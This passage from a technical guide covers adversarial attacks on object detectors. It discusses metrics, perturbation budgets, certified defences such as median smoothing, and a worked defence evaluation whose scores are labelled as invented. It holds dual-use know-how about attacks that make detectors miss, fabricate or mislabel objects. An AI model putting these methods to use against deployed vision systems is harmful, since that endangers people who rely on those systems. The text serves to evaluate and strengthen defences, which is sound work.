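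EBAD mostly changed labels and left the boxes in place. OSFD reduced mAP to about 6.6, but the detector still found about a quarter of the real objects with the right label, so many of the lost points must come from false boxes. PhantomSponges adds false objects and is designed to preserve the real detections. It may have created many boxes despite its small effect on mAP, because false boxes that rank below the true ones don't lower AP.

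CSR depends on location failures because its denominator includes every real object, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. If an attack hides 60 of 100 objects and leaves the other 40 correctly labelled, CSR falls to 40% even though no label is wrong. Dividing instead by the number of objects that still have a predicted box gives 100%, which measures only label accuracy.

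Success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. According to Winter and colleagues, EBAD counts a success when the target object has the chosen wrong label at an IoU above 0.3. ASC, a vanishing attack, treats a detection as correct only at an IoU above 0.5 and above a confidence threshold that depends on the detector. A report should state the IoU and confidence thresholds next to the result.

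### Why ε means different things in different papers

In EBAD, as in TOG, ε strictly limits the final change to any colour value. In CAA, it limits each step, so an attack with ε = 10 could in principle change a value by 30 after three steps in the same direction. OSFD with ε set to 5 produced a change of 7, so an OSFD result at this setting does not refute a developer's claim of robustness at 5/255.

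Even when measured correctly, the largest pixel change is a poor guide to visibility. Winter and colleagues compared the attacks using LPIPS, a distance based on the features that a neural network extracts from two images. OSFD images made on YOLOv3 had an LPIPS of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10, although OSFD's largest change was smaller. They conclude that LPIPS is the best measure of how visible a perturbation is. The L∞ limit is still the right one for testing a claim about an L∞ budget, and LPIPS can be reported alongside it.

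The limit on pixel changes can also be in the wrong units. Many detectors first subtract a mean from the colour values and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the code applies a limit of 0.031 after this step, the attacker can change the original image by only 0.007, or 1.8/255, and the weakened attack makes the defence look strong.

The evaluator can avoid all of these problems by measuring the budget on the finished images. After saving and reloading them, the code should calculate

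$$\varepsilon_{\text{actual}} = \max_{x}\;\max_j\; |x'_j - x_j|$$

at the size at which the attacker submits them, and print the result in steps of 1/255. The maximum has to cover all images, since an average could hide a few that broke the limit.

### Certified defences: the bound from below

A certificate gives a proven lower bound on robustness for the images it covers. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented the first certificate for object detectors in *Detection as Regression*. Their wrapper works with YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN without retraining.

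Their method, median smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, removes most of it with a denoiser and runs the detector on each copy. It then sorts the boxes so that those for the same object line up, and takes the median of each coordinate. The median suits this better than the mean because a few wild boxes barely move it. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the perturbation has an L2 size below $\varepsilon$, the attacked median must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

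$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.36$, the radius in their example images, and a noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$, the two limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The limits get closer together as the noisy copies agree more.

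Suppose a dog's true box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200), and the limits allow each edge to move by 5 pixels. Chiang and colleagues check all 16 combinations of extreme edges. The worst case is a box that shrinks on every side. Its IoU is 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the location is certified. If each edge could move by 15 pixels, the worst IoU would be 0.49 and the location would not be certified. The label must also be the same at both limits. Because the method estimates the percentiles from samples, the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

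The certified budget is very small. With colour values from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 0.36 lets an attacker change about 130 of the 519,168 values in a 416 × 416 image by 8/255 each, while TOG may change all of them by that much. Li and colleagues likewise note that certified methods for detectors work only with tiny perturbations.

Other certificates cover patch attacks. Winter and colleagues describe DetectorGuard (2021), which scans every location with a robust image classifier and gives a guarantee against patches that hide objects. ObjectSeeker (2023) masks out the patch without knowing its position or appearance, and includes a procedure to certify the result. Neither guarantee covers a faint perturbation across the whole image.

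A certificate gives a lower bound on the true robustness and an attack gives an upper bound, but only if both concern the same system, images, budget and metric. To test median smoothing, the evaluator therefore has to attack the smoothed detector rather than the base detector inside it. In another field, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares an L2 certificate with an L∞ attack of the same numerical size. The paper rightly calls this a consistency check rather than a proof, because the L∞ budget allows perturbations that the certificate doesn't cover.

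Croce and Hein give an example where the two bounds nearly meet. A classifier of handwritten digits had a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its developers' attack left its accuracy at 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. This narrowed the range for the true value from about three percentage points to 0.64. No detector result discussed here is nearly as precise, and for a detector without a certificate, the only guaranteed lower bound is zero.

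### A complete evaluation, with invented numbers

Suppose a developer protects SSD512 by shrinking each image to a random size and padding it with grey. The developer reports that the defended detector still scores at least 46 mAP on TOG images generated against the undefended model. The scores in this example are invented.

In the threat model, the attacker may change each colour value of the original photograph by up to 8/255 and wants to cause any kind of detection error. They know the weights, the code and the distribution of sizes and positions, but not the values drawn for a particular image. The evaluator measures mAP on the same 500 randomly selected VOC test images every time.

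On the undefended model, all five TOG variants reduce mAP to below 7, close to the published results, so the basic code works. The defence lowers mAP on clean images from 79.6 to 74.8.

**Attack.** The defence-aware version averages each gradient over 16 random draws. It takes 50 steps of 2/255 from each of two random starts, without early stopping. The evaluator measures mAP on new draws and gets the results in the "first run" column:

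| Attack (all scores invented) | Undefended | Defended, static | Defended, first run | Defended, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| TOG untargeted | 0.9 | 49.1 | **52.4** | 11.7 |
| TOG vanishing | 6.8 | 55.3 | 24.8 | 24.1 |
| TOG fabrication | 0.6 | 46.2 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| TOG mislabelling (ML) | 2.7 | 57.9 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
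| TOG mislabelling (LL) | 1.3 | 54.0 | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| Worst per image, all TOG variants | 0.4 | 44.0 | 16.8 | **10.9** |

The untargeted white-box attack leaves mAP at 52.4, while transferred images, made without any knowledge of the defence, leave it at 49.1. This is suspicious because a white-box attack should lower mAP at least as much as a transferred one. The defence might resist this particular loss function, or the code might be wrong.

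The evaluator first fixes the random size and position to a single draw, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for randomised defences. The detector still scores 50 mAP under attack, so randomness is not what makes the attack fail. A plot for one image shows the loss rising at almost every step, while the detector's confidence in the real dog also rises. The attack is therefore succeeding in raising the loss, but raising this loss does not make the detector miss the dog.

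Drawing the target boxes on the resized image shows the fault. The code moves the boxes for the mislabelling attacks, but the untargeted attack reads the true boxes from the annotation file without moving them. After the defence shrinks the image, the dog no longer lines up with its annotated box. SSD's loss then treats the candidate boxes on the dog as background, so raising that loss increases their dog scores.

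In the final run, the evaluator corrects the boxes, doubles the steps to 100 and repeats every attack. The untargeted attack now leaves 11.7 mAP, the lowest of the five. The upper bound is 10.9, whereas before the correction the evaluator would have reported 16.8. At the speed Chow and colleagues measured for SSD512, the final run would take about six days on one graphics card, or 18 hours on eight.

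The checks on the corrected untargeted attack give these results:

| Check (all scores invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| Budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32/255, with the step at a quarter of each | 51.0, 29.6, 11.7, 2.9 and 0.4 mAP |
| 200 steps instead of 100 | 11.4 mAP |
| Ten random starts instead of two | 11.3 mAP |
| 32 draws per step instead of 16 | 11.6 mAP |
| Best single transfer attack (static TOG fabrication) | 46.2 mAP |
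| Gradient-free search on 100 images, one fixed draw | Caused new errors on 31, and the gradient attack had caused at least as many on 30 of them |

None of these results suggests a serious fault. The gradient-free search did better on one image, which is worth examining but cannot change the conclusion much.

The evaluator reports: "On 500 VOC images, the defended SSD512 keeps at most 10.9 mAP against an L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 who knows everything except the random draws." Next to this, the evaluator gives the clean score, every row of the results table, the success rate for each targeted attack, and the number of steps, starts and draws. The evaluator also describes the corrected fault, because others who test this defence could easily make the same mistake, and releases the weights, the attack code, the list of images and the attacked images in a lossless format. Later papers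 that compare against this defence should then quote 10.9, not the developer's 46.
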